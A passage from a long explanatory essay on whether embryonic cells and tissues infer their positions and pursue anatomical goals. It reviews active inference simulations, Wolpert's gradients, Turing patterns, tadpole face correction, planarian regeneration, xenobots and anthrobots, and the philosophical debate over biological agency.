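| Pale colouring | 43 | 0 | 22 |
| Kinked body | 29 | 14 | 14 |
| Cleft cement gland | 27 | 0 | 19 |
| Malformed gut | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The drug clearly caused some defects, although the batches differed greatly. One batch had more than half of the abnormal faces, swellings and cases of pale colouring, while another had no abnormal faces.

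The experiment is weak evidence that cells make inferences. Pio-Lopez and colleagues concede that their models are not detailed enough to predict which defects a given drug will cause, so they could predict only that defects would occur. Many drugs harm embryos, and Levin had already reported defects from substances that act on dopamine and related pathways. The experiment did not measure precision, and thioridazine might cause harm in ways unrelated to it. The simulated repair provides a more specific prediction, but the researchers left testing it in living embryos to future work.

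### Reading a position from a gradient

In the late 1960s, the embryologist Lewis Wolpert proposed that cells acquire positional information, as if from a coordinate system, and develop accordingly. In the simplest version, the concentration of a chemical falls gradually from one end of a tissue to the other. Cells become blue where the concentration is above one threshold, red where it is below a second, lower threshold, and white in between, producing the pattern of a French flag.

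*Positional information and patterning revisited* (Wolpert, 2011) traces the idea to the embryologist Hans Driesch, who separated the two cells of an early sea urchin embryo and found that each grew into a small larva with normal proportions, like a smaller copy of a flag. Wolpert considers limb regeneration in amphibians the best evidence for positional values. In newts, the amount of the protein Prod1 changes steadily along the limb. But he doubts that simple diffusion can reliably create gradients, and he finds no good evidence for the quantitative details of any gradient.

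Friston and colleagues' simulation also contains a gradient. In Pio-Lopez and colleagues' equations for the model, one of a cell's inputs is its position on the plane, plus noise. The cells therefore start with something like Wolpert's coordinates, though they still have to work out which cell should go where. Friston and colleagues say that the gradient is not strictly necessary but makes the solution more robust in groups of more than four cells. It also determines which way the body points. The group of eight cells was large enough for the gradient to help, and the cells remained confused when the researchers weakened their response to the gradient.

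Fruit flies provide much stronger evidence that embryos use positional information in a way that resembles Bayesian inference. Petkova, Tkačik and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal decoding of information from a genetic network*, measured the activity of four genes along the length of fly embryos. They then used Bayes' rule to infer position from gene activity, as the cat's owner inferred the room from a noise. One gene alone left many positions ambiguous, but all four together gave the position to within about 1% of the embryo's length.

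To find out whether the embryo uses this information, Petkova and colleagues removed signals that the mother normally supplies, which made the activity of the four genes wrong for its position in the embryo. In embryos without the signal called Bicoid, the activity 23% of the way from front to back matched what normal embryos have at 75%. If the embryo interprets the genes as the researchers did, it should form a structure there that belongs near the back. A duplicate of the normal seventh stripe of gene activity did appear at the front.

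Petkova and colleagues correctly predicted 57 stripes across six kinds of mutant, nearly all to within the normal variation between embryos. They missed three stripes and predicted two that did not appear. They adjusted no parameters to fit the mutants, so this is strong evidence that the embryo responds to gene activity as a good estimator of position would.

This result supports only part of the active inference account. Petkova and colleagues did not need to assume that cells have a model of the whole body, or that they act to make their sensations match it. The mother's signals also provide the initial coordinates, so the fly embryo does not face the full circular problem. Wolpert also points out that the Bicoid gradient forms inside one large cell and does not have to pass between cells.

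### Patterns without knowledge of place

Cells can also form accurate patterns without determining their positions. Sharpe (2019), in *Wolpert's French Flag*, recalls that Wolpert himself proposed such a mechanism, the balancing model, in 1968. In a row of ten cells, the leftmost starts blue and the other nine start white. Blue cells release one substance and white cells another, and both substances spread evenly through the tissue. A cell at the border takes on the colour whose substance is scarcer. White cells at the border therefore turn blue, one at a time, until there are five of each colour. If someone removes four cells but leaves a blue cell at the left end, the remaining six become three blue and three white.

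In the balancing model, the two concentrations are the same everywhere, so they give a cell no information about its position. The row of cells still recovers its proportions after a cut, so this kind of recovery is not enough to show that cells infer their place. The divided embryo in Friston and colleagues' simulation is more complex, but it too must be compared with simpler mechanisms before it can count as evidence for inference.

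The mathematician Alan Turing proposed another mechanism in 1952. According to *Patterning of the Drosophila retina by the morphogenetic furrow*, it needs an activator that acts over a short distance and a repressor that spreads further. Where the activator is slightly more abundant, it outcompetes the repressor locally, while the repressor prevents other peaks nearby. Spots or stripes emerge from an almost uniform tissue, and their width depends on how far the activator spreads. In a larger tissue, a simple Turing system makes more stripes instead of wider ones, so it does not preserve proportions. Sharpe notes that modified versions can preserve them.

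| Account | What guides a cell | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Wolpert's gradient | Concentration of one chemical | Fixed concentrations at both ends |
| Wolpert's balancing model | Neighbours' types and the scarcer substance | Fixed cell types at the ends |
| Turing pattern | Local levels of activator and repressor | Nothing beyond random variation |
| Friston and colleagues' model | Differences from the sensations that a model of the body predicts | A gradient, which helps larger groups |

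Brückner and Tkačik (2023), in *Information content and optimization of self-organized developmental systems*, offer a way to measure the patterns that such mechanisms produce. They score a set of embryos by the diversity of cell types minus the variability of the pattern from one embryo to another:

U = S<sub>pat</sub> − S<sub>rep</sub>

S<sub>pat</sub> is the entropy of cell types when cells from all the embryos are pooled. S<sub>rep</sub> is the entropy of the whole pattern across embryos, divided by the number of cells. The score is the sum of positional information, which measures how well a cell's location predicts its type, and correlational information, which measures how much the types of other cells add to that prediction.

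An example is a set of embryos, each with a row of eight cells that alternate between red and blue. If half the embryos start with red and half with blue, S<sub>pat</sub> is 1 bit and S<sub>rep</sub> is 1/8 of a bit, so the score is 0.875 bits. All of it is correlational, because a cell's location doesn't predict its colour. If every embryo starts with red, the score is 1 bit and all of it is positional.

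Brückner and Tkačik applied this measure to several models of self-organisation, including Turing-type models, and found conditions under which each produced reproducible patterns. In one model, lateral inhibition, cells suppress a certain fate in their neighbours. *Collective is different* (2025) finds that success in such a system depends on asymmetric communication between inhibiting and inhibited cells. Cells can therefore break their initial symmetry through local interactions, without any model of the body. An embryo with high positional information has cells of the right type in the right places, but we cannot tell from this alone how they got there.

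The inference account is worth adopting only if it makes predictions that simpler mechanisms do not. In Wolpert's gradient model, a cell in the wrong place changes its type to suit its location. In active inference, the cell can also move to a location that suits the type it has already inferred for itself. Modellers could add movement to a gradient model only by adding a separate rule. In active inference, the same prediction errors drive belief updates, movement and signal release, so a change in precision should affect all three together in a predictable way. Researchers could test this by fitting both kinds of model to the same embryos and comparing their predictions for new disturbances.

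### The same plan in every cell

All of the simulated cells start with a complete and correct description of the finished body, and Friston and colleagues' argument that the cells will find their places depends on this assumption. If four cells had a model of a one-headed body and the other four had a model of a two-headed body, no arrangement could fulfil all their predictions, though the cells could still reduce their errors for a time.

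An animal's cells share a common descent, which makes some agreement among them likely, but sharing a genome does not necessarily mean sharing a model of the body. Friston and colleagues hypothesise that genes encode the model's parameters, and suggest that cells might learn some of them during growth. They call the model in their simulation fairly arbitrary. Researchers who train neural cellular automata avoid writing such a model by hand, because training finds a local rule that produces the desired shape.

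Cells that share the right body plan can sometimes overcome false beliefs about their own role. In one of Pio-Lopez and colleagues' simulations, all eight cells began with a strong belief that they were intestine cells. They remained that type for 28 steps, then partly recovered their proper types and moved towards their places, although the head and tail remained imperfect. All the cells still had the same table of places and signals, which they could use to correct themselves. The simulation does not show that cells could recover if they disagreed about the body plan.

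The ensembles of neurons that Ramstead and colleagues simulated also depended on a shared model. An AI collective would be comparable if every agent already had the same correct specification of the finished work. The eight-cell simulation suggests how such agents could divide roles without a central coordinator. It does not show how to bring agents with different goals into agreement.

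## Evidence that tissues pursue an anatomical goal

Lyons and colleagues attribute small goals to a single cell, such as keeping the right acidity, and goals on a scale far larger than any one cell to an embryo or a regenerating limb. Friston and colleagues could write such a goal into their simulated cells, but biologists can't observe one directly in real cells, so they look for its effects. If a tissue regulates its form as a thermostat regulates temperature, it should reach the same form from different starting points, take another route when the usual one is blocked, and stop growing once it reaches that form.

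These signs are not sufficient evidence of a goal. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl settles at the bottom, and a soap bubble becomes round again after a gust of wind, though neither compares its state with a target. In Wolpert's balancing model, a row of cells recovers its proportions without any stored pattern. One way to detect a collective goal is to change the state of a whole organ while leaving each cell's immediate surroundings unchanged. Cells that regulate the organ's form should then change their behavior, whereas cells that follow local rules will not.

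Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, proposes a more practical standard. Researchers should determine by experiment how much agency to attribute to a system, choosing the amount that lets them predict and control it most efficiently. By this standard, the idea of an anatomical goal is useful if researchers can change the goal and the cells then build the new anatomy without step-by-step direction. One possible example is a planarian flatworm that grows two heads after a drug briefly closes its gap junctions. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that such worms keep regenerating two heads long after the drug has gone.

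### Split and fused embryos

An early human embryo that splits in two can develop into identical twins, each with a complete body. *Bioelectric networks* treats this as evidence that cells recognise a departure from the normal path and adjust. Embryos can also compensate for having too many cells. When researchers press two eight-cell mouse embryos together, they can develop into one mouse of normal size.

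A simpler explanation is that early cells have not yet committed to a fate and respond to signals from a small organising region. In the early twentieth century, the embryologist Hans Spemann divided newt embryos by tightening a loop of hair around them. A half that contained part of the organising region grew into a small but complete embryo, while a half with none of it became a mass of belly tissue. The remaining cells could therefore restore the missing half only if they included a source of the signals.

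If the gradients from that source shrink to fit a smaller embryo, they would also explain its normal proportions. Researchers could test this by holding a gradient at its full width in a half-sized embryo. If the body still had normal proportions, the cells would have to be measuring the embryo's size some other way.

Fankhauser's newts, which had normal-sized organs despite their oversized cells, are a harder case. Several cells normally together form the wall of a kidney tubule, but *Bioelectric networks* describes how, when the cells become truly huge, a single cell bends around itself to make the tube. The tissue reaches the same form by a different mechanism. A physical constraint, such as the pressure of the fluid inside, might still set the tube's width. Changing that pressure would show whether the width follows it or returns to its former value.

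### Cut worms and regrown limbs

According to *Modeling Planarian Regeneration*, researchers have tried almost every conceivable cut on planarians, and most of these cuts lead to a complete worm.

However, the timing of the cuts can matter. When a fragment of the planarian *Dugesia japonica* loses both ends at once, it regenerates into a normal worm. If the second cut comes between 12 hours and three days after the first, the fragment occasionally grows a head at both ends or a tail at both ends. The same parts are missing in either case, so if regeneration worked by comparing the fragment with a fixed plan of the worm, the result should be the same. The abnormal worms are easier to explain if each wound responds to gradients that remain in the tissue, and the first wound has begun to change those gradients before the second cut. A stored target could also explain them if the first wound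 alters it, but this explanation would have to predict which fragments will regenerate abnormally.

Planarians also respond differently to losing a large piece of the body than to a minor wound. This "missing tissue" response resembles the error signal that a regulating system would need, but *Cellular and Molecular Responses Unique to Major Injury Are Dispensable* (2019) finds that the worms can regenerate without it. Planarian stem cells constantly replace old cells even in uninjured worms, and the same process, guided by positional information, may be enough to rebuild a head. The finding rules out one candidate for the error signal, though the worm might detect the error another way.

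An axolotl regrows only the part of a limb that it has lost. Its tissues might do this by comparing the stump with a complete limb, but they could also follow a local rule, in which cells remember their position along the limb and those at the wound grow whatever belongs farther out.

In the 1950s, an experiment on salamanders distinguished between these explanations. Researchers attached the hand end of a limb to the animal's flank, waited for it to heal in place, and then cut through the upper arm, which left the limb pointing backwards. The exposed end would have had to grow a shoulder to complete a normal limb, but it grew a second elbow, forearm and hand, as the local rule predicts. Derivatives of vitamin A can make an axolotl regrow an entire arm from a cut at the wrist, apparently because they change the positional information stored in the cells.

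Local memory doesn't by itself explain why growth stops at the right size. When researchers graft a limb bud from a large salamander species onto a smaller species, the limb grows to the size typical of the donor. Its final size must therefore depend mainly on the limb itself rather than on a comparison with the rest of the body. This is consistent with a set point in the limb's own cells.

Levin also cites an experiment in which a tail grafted to an amphibian's flank slowly became more like a limb. Cells at the tip of the tail were surrounded by other tail cells, so their immediate surroundings don't obviously explain why they formed fingers. But fairly crude stimulation can make a newt's flank produce limbs. In the 1920s, embryologists found that grafting the beginnings of an ear there could induce an extra leg. The grafted tail may have had a similar effect, or cells from the flank may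 have moved into it. The tail grafts date from the 1950s, before researchers could mark cells genetically. Repeating them with marked cells would show whether the fingers grew from the tail or from the host. Placing a barrier between the tail and the flank could then test whether the change depends on signals from the flank.

### Tadpoles with scrambled faces

Frog tadpoles provide stronger evidence of correction. Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012) injected messenger RNA into one cell of two-cell embryos to interfere with a proton pump on that side. The tadpoles developed malformed faces, and the researchers followed 32 landmarks on their heads as they grew. The jaws and the arches that support the gills became much more normal. The eyes and nostrils also improved, but less consistently. According to *Bioelectric networks*, the organs took unusual paths and travelled different distances as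 needed. A fixed instruction to move an eye one millimetre forward would carry some eyes too far and leave others short.

Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues, in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles* (2019), tried four other ways to disrupt the face. They exposed embryos to ethanol or to one of two drugs, or injected a synthetic molecule that hinders cartilage formation. They examined the cartilage at several stages of development before the tadpoles began to turn into frogs. The team worked at Tufts University, as Levin does, so the replication was not fully independent.

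| Treatment | Defect counted | Stage 45 | Stage 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine | Severe | More than 60% | 13% |
| Ethanol | Severe | 24% | 12% |
| Cartilage inhibitor | Any noticeable | About 80% | 43% |
| ICI 118,551 | Severe or missing cartilage | 90–98% | 90–98% |

No more than 10% of untreated tadpoles had moderate or severe defects at any stage. Pio-Lopez and colleagues used the drug thioridazine to produce abnormal faces, many of which might have improved if the tadpoles had grown older. When Pinet and colleagues treated tadpoles with the same drug, the angle between the nostrils and the midline differed from normal by more than 10 degrees at stage 45 but by less than 3 degrees at stage 49.

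The percentages in the table come from different animals at each stage, because staining the cartilage requires killing the tadpole. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the worst-affected tadpoles dying. But the researchers also followed individual tadpoles, and most of those with misshapen eyes after thioridazine matched the untreated animals by stage 50. Some improved greatly in one eye but not the other.

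Ordinary growth could explain part of the correction. Pinet and colleagues cite evidence that the faces of normal tadpoles also become more alike during this period. Muscles and cartilage pull on each other as they grow, so each tissue might remodel to relieve local strain, without any comparison to a normal face.

*Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* (Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin, 2025) found that muscles sometimes recovered even where the corresponding cartilage did not, which suggests that the tissues do not correct themselves as a single unit. Both Tufts studies also found that genes for enzymes that break down and remodel tissue were more active while faces were recovering. These enzymes could reshape a jaw, but their activity doesn't explain how the tissue detects that the jaw is out of place.

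Jones and colleagues also found a defect that tadpoles do not correct. After exposure to the drug ivermectin, the tadpoles' jaws were too narrow at stage 45 and narrower still at stage 49. Their eyes were normally shaped at the earlier stage but became abnormal later. Jones and colleagues suggest that nerves may matter, because ivermectin left the tadpoles with too few peripheral nerves, while thioridazine left them with nerves that branched too much. However, the two drugs differ in many other ways, and each cartilage measurement comes from only one experiment, with 24 to 30 animals per treatment. Restoring the nerves in ivermectin tadpoles would test the suggestion more directly.

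Researchers could test whether a face corrects towards a target by moving healthy organs surgically instead of using drugs. They could shift an eye towards the midline in some tadpoles and away from it in others, by different distances. If the face corrects errors, the eyes should then move in opposite directions and each stop at its proper place, whereas ordinary growth should push them all in much the same direction. If the correction continued after researchers had removed the tissue next to the eye, local strain would be a less likely explanation.

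### Planarians in barium

Anatomy can also remain the same while the chemistry of the cells changes. In *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria* (2019), Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues placed planarians in barium chloride, which blocks potassium channels in cell membranes. The worms' heads degenerated, but the worms then grew new heads that tolerated barium. The activity of relatively few genes had changed. Levin's group regards this as a form of problem-solving, and asks how the worms find a workable combination of gene activity among the immense number possible.

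The original study pooled tissue from many worms and did not separate the effects of barium from those of regeneration. In *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026) tried to correct both problems by sequencing RNA from 12 individual worms that had regrown their heads in barium, six that had regrown from tail pieces in plain water, and six intact worms.

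Of nearly 40,000 genes, 132 differed in activity between the barium worms and the intact ones, while 1,853 differed between the worms regrown from tails and the intact ones. Only 42 genes were on both lists, so most of the changes in the barium worms were not part of the usual response to regrowing a body. Some of the changes were in immune genes and may have been a reaction to bacteria that fed on the dead heads.

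Ten of the barium worms had similar patterns of gene activity, and the other two differed somewhat. Kapsetaki and colleagues consider a second solution possible but not established. Worms living alone and those living in groups of 30 consistently differed in only two transcripts, the RNA copies that cells make from genes.

Individual cells might adapt to barium without any help from the tissue. Planarians have faced disturbed ion levels before, even though barium may be new to them, so each cell could use an inherited stress response to adjust its own pumps and channels until its ions return to normal. Cells that adjusted badly might also die, leaving the better-adjusted ones to rebuild the head. Some worms died, and the researchers sequenced only worms with fully regrown heads, so the data reveal little about unsuccessful attempts.

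Researchers could expose separated stem cells to barium and compare them with cells in an intact worm. If both groups changed in the same way, the collective would not be needed to explain the changes. The case for a collective solution would be much stronger if only the connected cells found a workable pattern of changes, or if cells far from an injured region changed in ways that helped that region.

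### Where repair fails

Adult mammals usually close a deep wound with scar tissue. Young children can regrow the tip of a finger but not a whole finger. A young tadpole can regrow a leg, but an adult clawed frog usually grows only a spike of cartilage. Even the tadpoles that corrected misshapen faces could not grow missing parts. Pinet and colleagues found that tadpoles did not later grow facial cartilage that ICI 118,551 had prevented from forming.

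A tissue that fails to regrow a part might still have a target but lack the cells or signals to reach it, or a scar might close the wound before regrowth can begin. These explanations are plausible, but they make the theory hard to test if every successful repair counts as evidence for a target and no failure counts against one. Researchers could test them by preventing scarring and supplying a general growth signal that doesn't specify which parts to make. If the wound then grew the right structure and stopped, a target or some other source of positional information must have survived the injury. Shapeless growth would suggest that the tissue lacked information about form.

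### Xenobots and anthrobots

In an ordinary animal, recovery may come from a repair programme shaped by natural selection. Biologists have therefore studied cells in bodies with no such history, such as xenobots, which are small moving bodies made from the embryonic cells of *Xenopus* frogs. To design the first xenobots, the developers simulated bodies made of soft parts, some of which contracted. The program kept the designs that moved best, varied them, and tested the new versions. The developers then shaped frog skin and heart muscle cells by hand to match selected designs.

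The computer mainly contributed the arrangement of the parts. *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* explains that the simulation treated the timing of the heart cells' contractions as random, and that the search found shapes that could still move. The simulation also predicted that two xenobots would sometimes collide, circle each other and separate, which the living ones did. The computer selected the shapes for movement, so the xenobots' ability to move is not evidence that the cells had movement as a goal.

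Later xenobots form without a computer-generated design. In *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality in cells*, Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2025) cut out the part of a frog embryo that would normally become skin and kept it in salt water. After a week it had become a ball that swam by beating the cilia (tiny hairs) on its surface. The team found at least 537 transcripts that were more abundant in these xenobots than in embryos of the same age, even after excluding genes typical of skin. Sound vibrations also changed how the xenobots moved, but not how the embryos moved.

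Biologists have used the same pieces of embryo for decades to study how skin and cilia form. Frog embryos normally have ciliated skin, so a ball of it will swim when nothing holds it in place. The changes in gene activity show that cells respond strongly to leaving the embryo, but they don't show that the ball has a target form. To test for one, researchers could rearrange its cells in several ways and see whether each ball restored the same layout of cell types, even when simple sorting and surface tension would not produce that layout.

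Xenobots can also gather loose embryonic cells into piles, some of which become new swimming xenobots. A computer search found that C-shaped parents could keep this process going for more generations than round ones. This could happen without copying being a goal, because a moving object can sweep particles together, and loose frog cells readily stick together and grow cilia. To test this, researchers could scatter the piles as they formed. If the xenobots changed their paths to rebuild the piles, this would be evidence that they regulate how they make copies, but if they kept to their usual paths, sweeping would be a sufficient explanation.

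Anthrobots grow from adult human airway cells, without computer design or sculpting. In *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) grew single cells in a gel for two weeks into balls with cilia on the inside. When they moved the balls to a liquid, the cilia came to face outwards within about a week. Three other groups have made similar balls with outward-facing cilia by different methods, so the basic form is reproducible.

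Only about half of the 2,281 balls moved, swimming at 5 to 50 micrometres per second in paths that depended on their shape. Small, smooth balls with cilia all around them mostly stayed in place or wiggled, probably because the forces cancelled out. *AggreBots*, on a related kind of cilia-driven body, also attributes movement to the type and arrangement of the cells, so this kind of movement can be explained without a goal.

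In ten trials, Gumuskaya and colleagues scratched a gap in a layer of human nerve cells and placed a clump of anthrobots across it. The clump stayed attached to both sides in five trials, and in all five, nerve cells filled the gap beneath it within three days. A piece of agarose gel had no such effect, so contact alone was not enough. The clump may have released substances that encourage growth or given the nerve cells a living surface to cross. Testing clumps of other living cells, and fluid in which anthrobots had been growing, would help to distinguish these possibilities from a response specific to anthrobots.

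*The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots* (2025) describes the most direct test of whether anthrobots restore their own shape. Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues damaged 23 anthrobots with a needle. Sixteen regained their original shape, six recovered partly, and one did not recover. Nearly all the recovery happened within 20 minutes, with no further improvement over the next three days. Anthrobots that had split in two never rejoined.

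The researchers attribute this recovery to the general behaviour of epithelium, the sheet-like tissue that lines the airways. An elastic ball would also spring back quickly and then stop. To look for a set point, they could hold anthrobots in a different shape for several days, long enough for the elastic tension to fade, and then release them. A merely elastic body would keep much of its new shape. If the anthrobots slowly returned to their own original shapes, including irregular ones that surface tension would not favour, their cells would have retained something about those shapes.

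## Whether cells and tissues really have goals

An axolotl's regrowing limb stops growing when it is complete, and a biologist might say that the limb has reached its goal. The biologist could mean that the limb corrects departures from a set point, that natural selection favoured limbs that regrow, that describing limbs as having goals helps people predict what they do, or that something in the limb represents the finished limb. Each of these claims needs different evidence, but people can easily mistake support for one as support for another.

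### Four senses of "goal"

A goal can be a set point that feedback restores, but it can also be a function, the effect for which natural selection has preserved a trait. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, uses freshwater plankton to show how the two can differ. The plankton swim up and down over the day, which keeps the light around them fairly constant, but the benefit is probably that it keeps them away from predators. In a tank with no predators, they should still change depth in response to a lamp.

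In what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the "intentional stance", an observer treats a system as having beliefs and desires because this lets them predict its behaviour. For example, someone playing chess against a computer can better predict its moves by assuming that it is trying to win, whatever is happening in its circuits.

A represented aim is an internal state that stands for an outcome and helps to bring it about. Such an aim can concern something that no longer exists, as in Okasha's example of a salmon swimming towards its native stream after the stream has dried up. Feedback from the stream can't explain where the fish is heading.

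| | Set point | Evolved function | Useful stance | Represented aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No, its purpose comes from a designer | Yes | At most the number on the dial |
| River reaching the sea | No | No | Adds little to gravity and slope | No |
| Regenerating limb | Plausible but unproven | Probably | Yes, if it leads to better experiments | Disputed |
| Person walking to the sea | Yes, in correcting the route | Not necessarily for this walk | Yes | Yes |

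Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, follow the philosopher Ernest Nagel in attributing two features to goal-directed behaviour. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity is the tendency to find that course from different starting points. These criteria make it hard to exclude a river, which has both features. If a landslide blocks the channel, the water rises until it spills over and flows on, and rain from either side of the valley ends up in the river. Yet nothing in the river compares its position with that of the sea, and it would flow into a desert basin instead if the land sloped that way.

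Babcock and McShea accept cases like this, and count a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed. Nagel tried to rule out a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, but Okasha concludes that no definition based on behaviour alone both excludes the marble and identifies which goal a process has. Even a thermostat's behaviour leaves it unclear whether it regulates the temperature of the room or of its own sensor, because a candle held near the sensor turns the heating off while the room is still cold. To find out what a system regulates, we have to look for its sensor and its stored setting. A river has neither, and biologists are still looking for both in limbs.

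### Agency as an experimental question

Levin's TAME framework uses experiments to settle how much agency to attribute to a system. It belongs to the field of basal cognition, which studies the origins of cognition in cells and organisms without brains. Levin ranks systems by "persuadability", the kind of tool that changes their behaviour most efficiently. Changing what a mechanical clock does requires altering its parts, while a thermostat needs only a new setting. A dog can learn from rewards, and a person may respond to an argument. A limb's place on this scale can't be decided in advance from its materials or origin.

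In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) define an agent as a system that can promote its goals. They hold that a system has a goal whenever researchers can usefully apply control theory, behavioural science or similar tools to it. On this view, an embryo can have the goal of forming a child even if it dies before birth. Following the psychologist William James, they define intelligence as the ability to reach a goal by different means. It comes in degrees and requires at least persistence and plasticity, which a thermostat has and a lump of granite lacks. They do not claim that cells think as people do, and they leave open how conscious experience arises.

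Critics say that cells merely follow the laws of chemistry, but Levin and Resnik reply that brains do too. We could in principle describe a computer by the movement of its electrons, but programmers work with algorithms because they are more useful. Researchers, they argue, should likewise choose the description that leads to new discoveries and lets them control a system with the least effort. In one experiment, a 24-hour treatment led a frog to regrow a leg over the next year and a half, without anyone having to direct the individual cells.

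When a small trigger produces a large, organised result, most of the organisation was already in the system, but this doesn't show that the system has a goal. Pressing a button on a music player produces a whole symphony, but the player cannot correct a wrong note. Levin and Resnik accept that complexity is not enough to show a goal, and that researchers must disturb a system to find out what it can do. They also accept that some simple regulation may be explained without mentioning agency.

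Useful descriptions can also mislead. Okasha mentions *Portia* spiders, which scan the ground and then take a detour to their prey, as if they had planned the route. Experiments showed that they follow a rule based on the horizontal lines in their field of view. Bourrat and Barron (2026) give the example of worker bees in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*. Biologists once explained workers by saying that their role was to serve the queen, which hid how much the workers collectively control her. Bourrat and Barron still recommend such shorthand for generating hypotheses, as long as nobody mistakes it for the mechanism.

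They also complain that Levin's writings leave unclear whether cells have goals or only behave as if they did. Levin and Resnik call the detection of agency "observer-dependent", which suggests that attributing goals is a stance the observer takes, but they also describe flatworm tissue as storing a representation of what to build. If goals exist only where goal-based tools work best, a limb would lose its goal once someone invented a mechanistic model that was easier to use and more accurate than any model with goals, even though the limb's cells had not changed. If the goal is instead a set point or a stored representation, it would still be there.

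### Intelligence as efficient search

In 2025, Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, proposed a measure of intelligence that applies with or without a brain. Researchers first describe a problem space: the states a system can be in, the moves it can make and their costs, the moves that are impossible, how good each state is, and how far ahead the system can look. They then compare the expected cost of reaching a goal by random moves with the expected cost for the real system:

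K = log<sub>10</sub>(τ<sub>blind</sub> / τ<sub>agent</sub>)

A system with K = 0 does no better than chance, and each additional unit means a tenfold gain in efficiency.

Their simpler example is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which crawls towards a chemical signal. The target is 100 micrometres away, about ten cell lengths. An amoeba wandering at random spreads over 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. Dividing the squared distance, 10,000 square micrometres, by this rate gives a blind search time of 250 to 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. Guided by the signal, the amoeba takes about 100 seconds. This is 150 to 200 times faster than blind search, so K is between 2.18 and 2.30. Another standard formula for random search halves the blind search time and lowers K to between 1.88 and 2.00.

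Running water can score almost as well. Suppose a stream descends 100 steps from its spring to the sea. It needs 100 moves, while a walker who goes up or down at random, and cannot climb above the spring, needs 10,000 on average, so K is 2. Chis-Ciure and Levin can avoid this result because they require the random search to obey the same physical constraints as the system. Water cannot flow uphill, so the random search may not go uphill either, and K falls to 0. An amoeba, however, is physically able to crawl the wrong way. The measure therefore depends on first working out which of the moves a system doesn't make are physically impossible for it, which is much harder for a tissue than for a stream.

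K also depends heavily on the modeller's other assumptions, as the example of the planarians that regrew their heads in barium shows. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that a worm must find the right combination of ten genes among about 2,700 whose activity changed. There are about 5.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> combinations, so 100,000 stem cells each trying a new one every 30 hours would need about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> years to try them all. The worms took 37 days, so K is about 21. But if the search involves only the 132 genes that Kapsetaki and colleagues found to differ between barium worms and intact ones, the same calculation gives a K of about 8. K is lower still if many combinations would work.

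Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as good as the random search used as its baseline, and that it doesn't by itself establish cognition in a demanding sense. They consider it an advantage that researchers have to state their choice of baseline openly. K also cannot distinguish a worm that works out a solution from one that inherited it. If planarian cells used an inherited stress response, they would far outperform blind search without searching at all. It would be better to compare them with the simplest inherited rule that could produce the same recovery.

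*Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (Watson, 2023) proposes measuring how well a system resolves conflicts between its parts, which requires giving up short-term gains for longer-term ones. This measure is harder for a stream to satisfy, because water never climbs a ridge to reach a steeper valley beyond. A tissue would satisfy it if its cells temporarily moved the organ further from its final form because the direct route was blocked.

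### The case against biological agency

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, reject the idea that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They recognise two kinds of goal-directedness: adaptation, which natural selection explains, and the pursuit of mental aims by animals with complex nervous systems. Beyond these, they see nothing common to yeast, ferns and mammals that "agency" could explain.

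An account of the feedback between clotting, inflammation and cell division can tell us how a wound heals and when it will fail to, whereas saying that the organism has the goal of healing tells us neither. DiFrisco and Gawne also find persistence and plasticity too permissive as criteria for having a goal, since animals reliably tend towards death from many different starting points, yet nobody considers death their goal.

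Levin also argues that because minds evolved gradually, no generation of parents without cognition suddenly had offspring with it, and he concludes that there is no sharp line between real and merely apparent cognition. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that flight also evolved gradually, but it doesn't help to say that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly a little. The comparison is fair within limits. Gradual evolution makes a precise boundary unlikely, but it doesn't tell us whether a particular cell has cognition, lacks it or falls in between.

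The wound example is a weaker objection to a specific hypothesis about a set point. If a tissue stores a target, changing the stored value should change where growth stops, and disabling the sensor should make growth stop in the wrong place. The two-headed flatworms might have a changed target. DiFrisco and Gawne explain healing by feedback mechanisms that natural selection has tuned, so they have no reason to reject such a hypothesis, though they would object to calling such mechanisms agency.

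Several defenders of agency say that the critique misrepresents them. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the biologist Sonia Sultan replies that agency in her sense is a physical, testable property and involves no conscious desire. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball agrees that claims of agency beyond the reach of mechanism would need strong proof, but says that DiFrisco and Gawne have "tilted at a broad target". These replies answer the charge of mysticism but do less to show what experimenters gain from using the word "agency". Okasha tells Quanta that agency often seems to be only a fancy synonym for flexible behaviour, and *Is Life Just Different?* concedes that no theory of agency yet supplies a research programme.

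Defenders also disagree about what counts as agency. *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, by Newman, Benítez and colleagues, distinguishes physically inevitable processes, such as a ball rolling down a slope, from evolved processes with reliable outcomes, such as embryonic development. It reserves agency for systems that can respond to the same situation in more than one way. A slime mould finding its way through a maze may qualify, but a bird embryo forming its segments does not. Levin treats the reliability of development as a sign that cells are pursuing a goal, while Newman and colleagues see it as the mark of an evolved routine, so a limb that always regrew in the same way would be poor evidence of agency for them.

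### Must a goal be represented?

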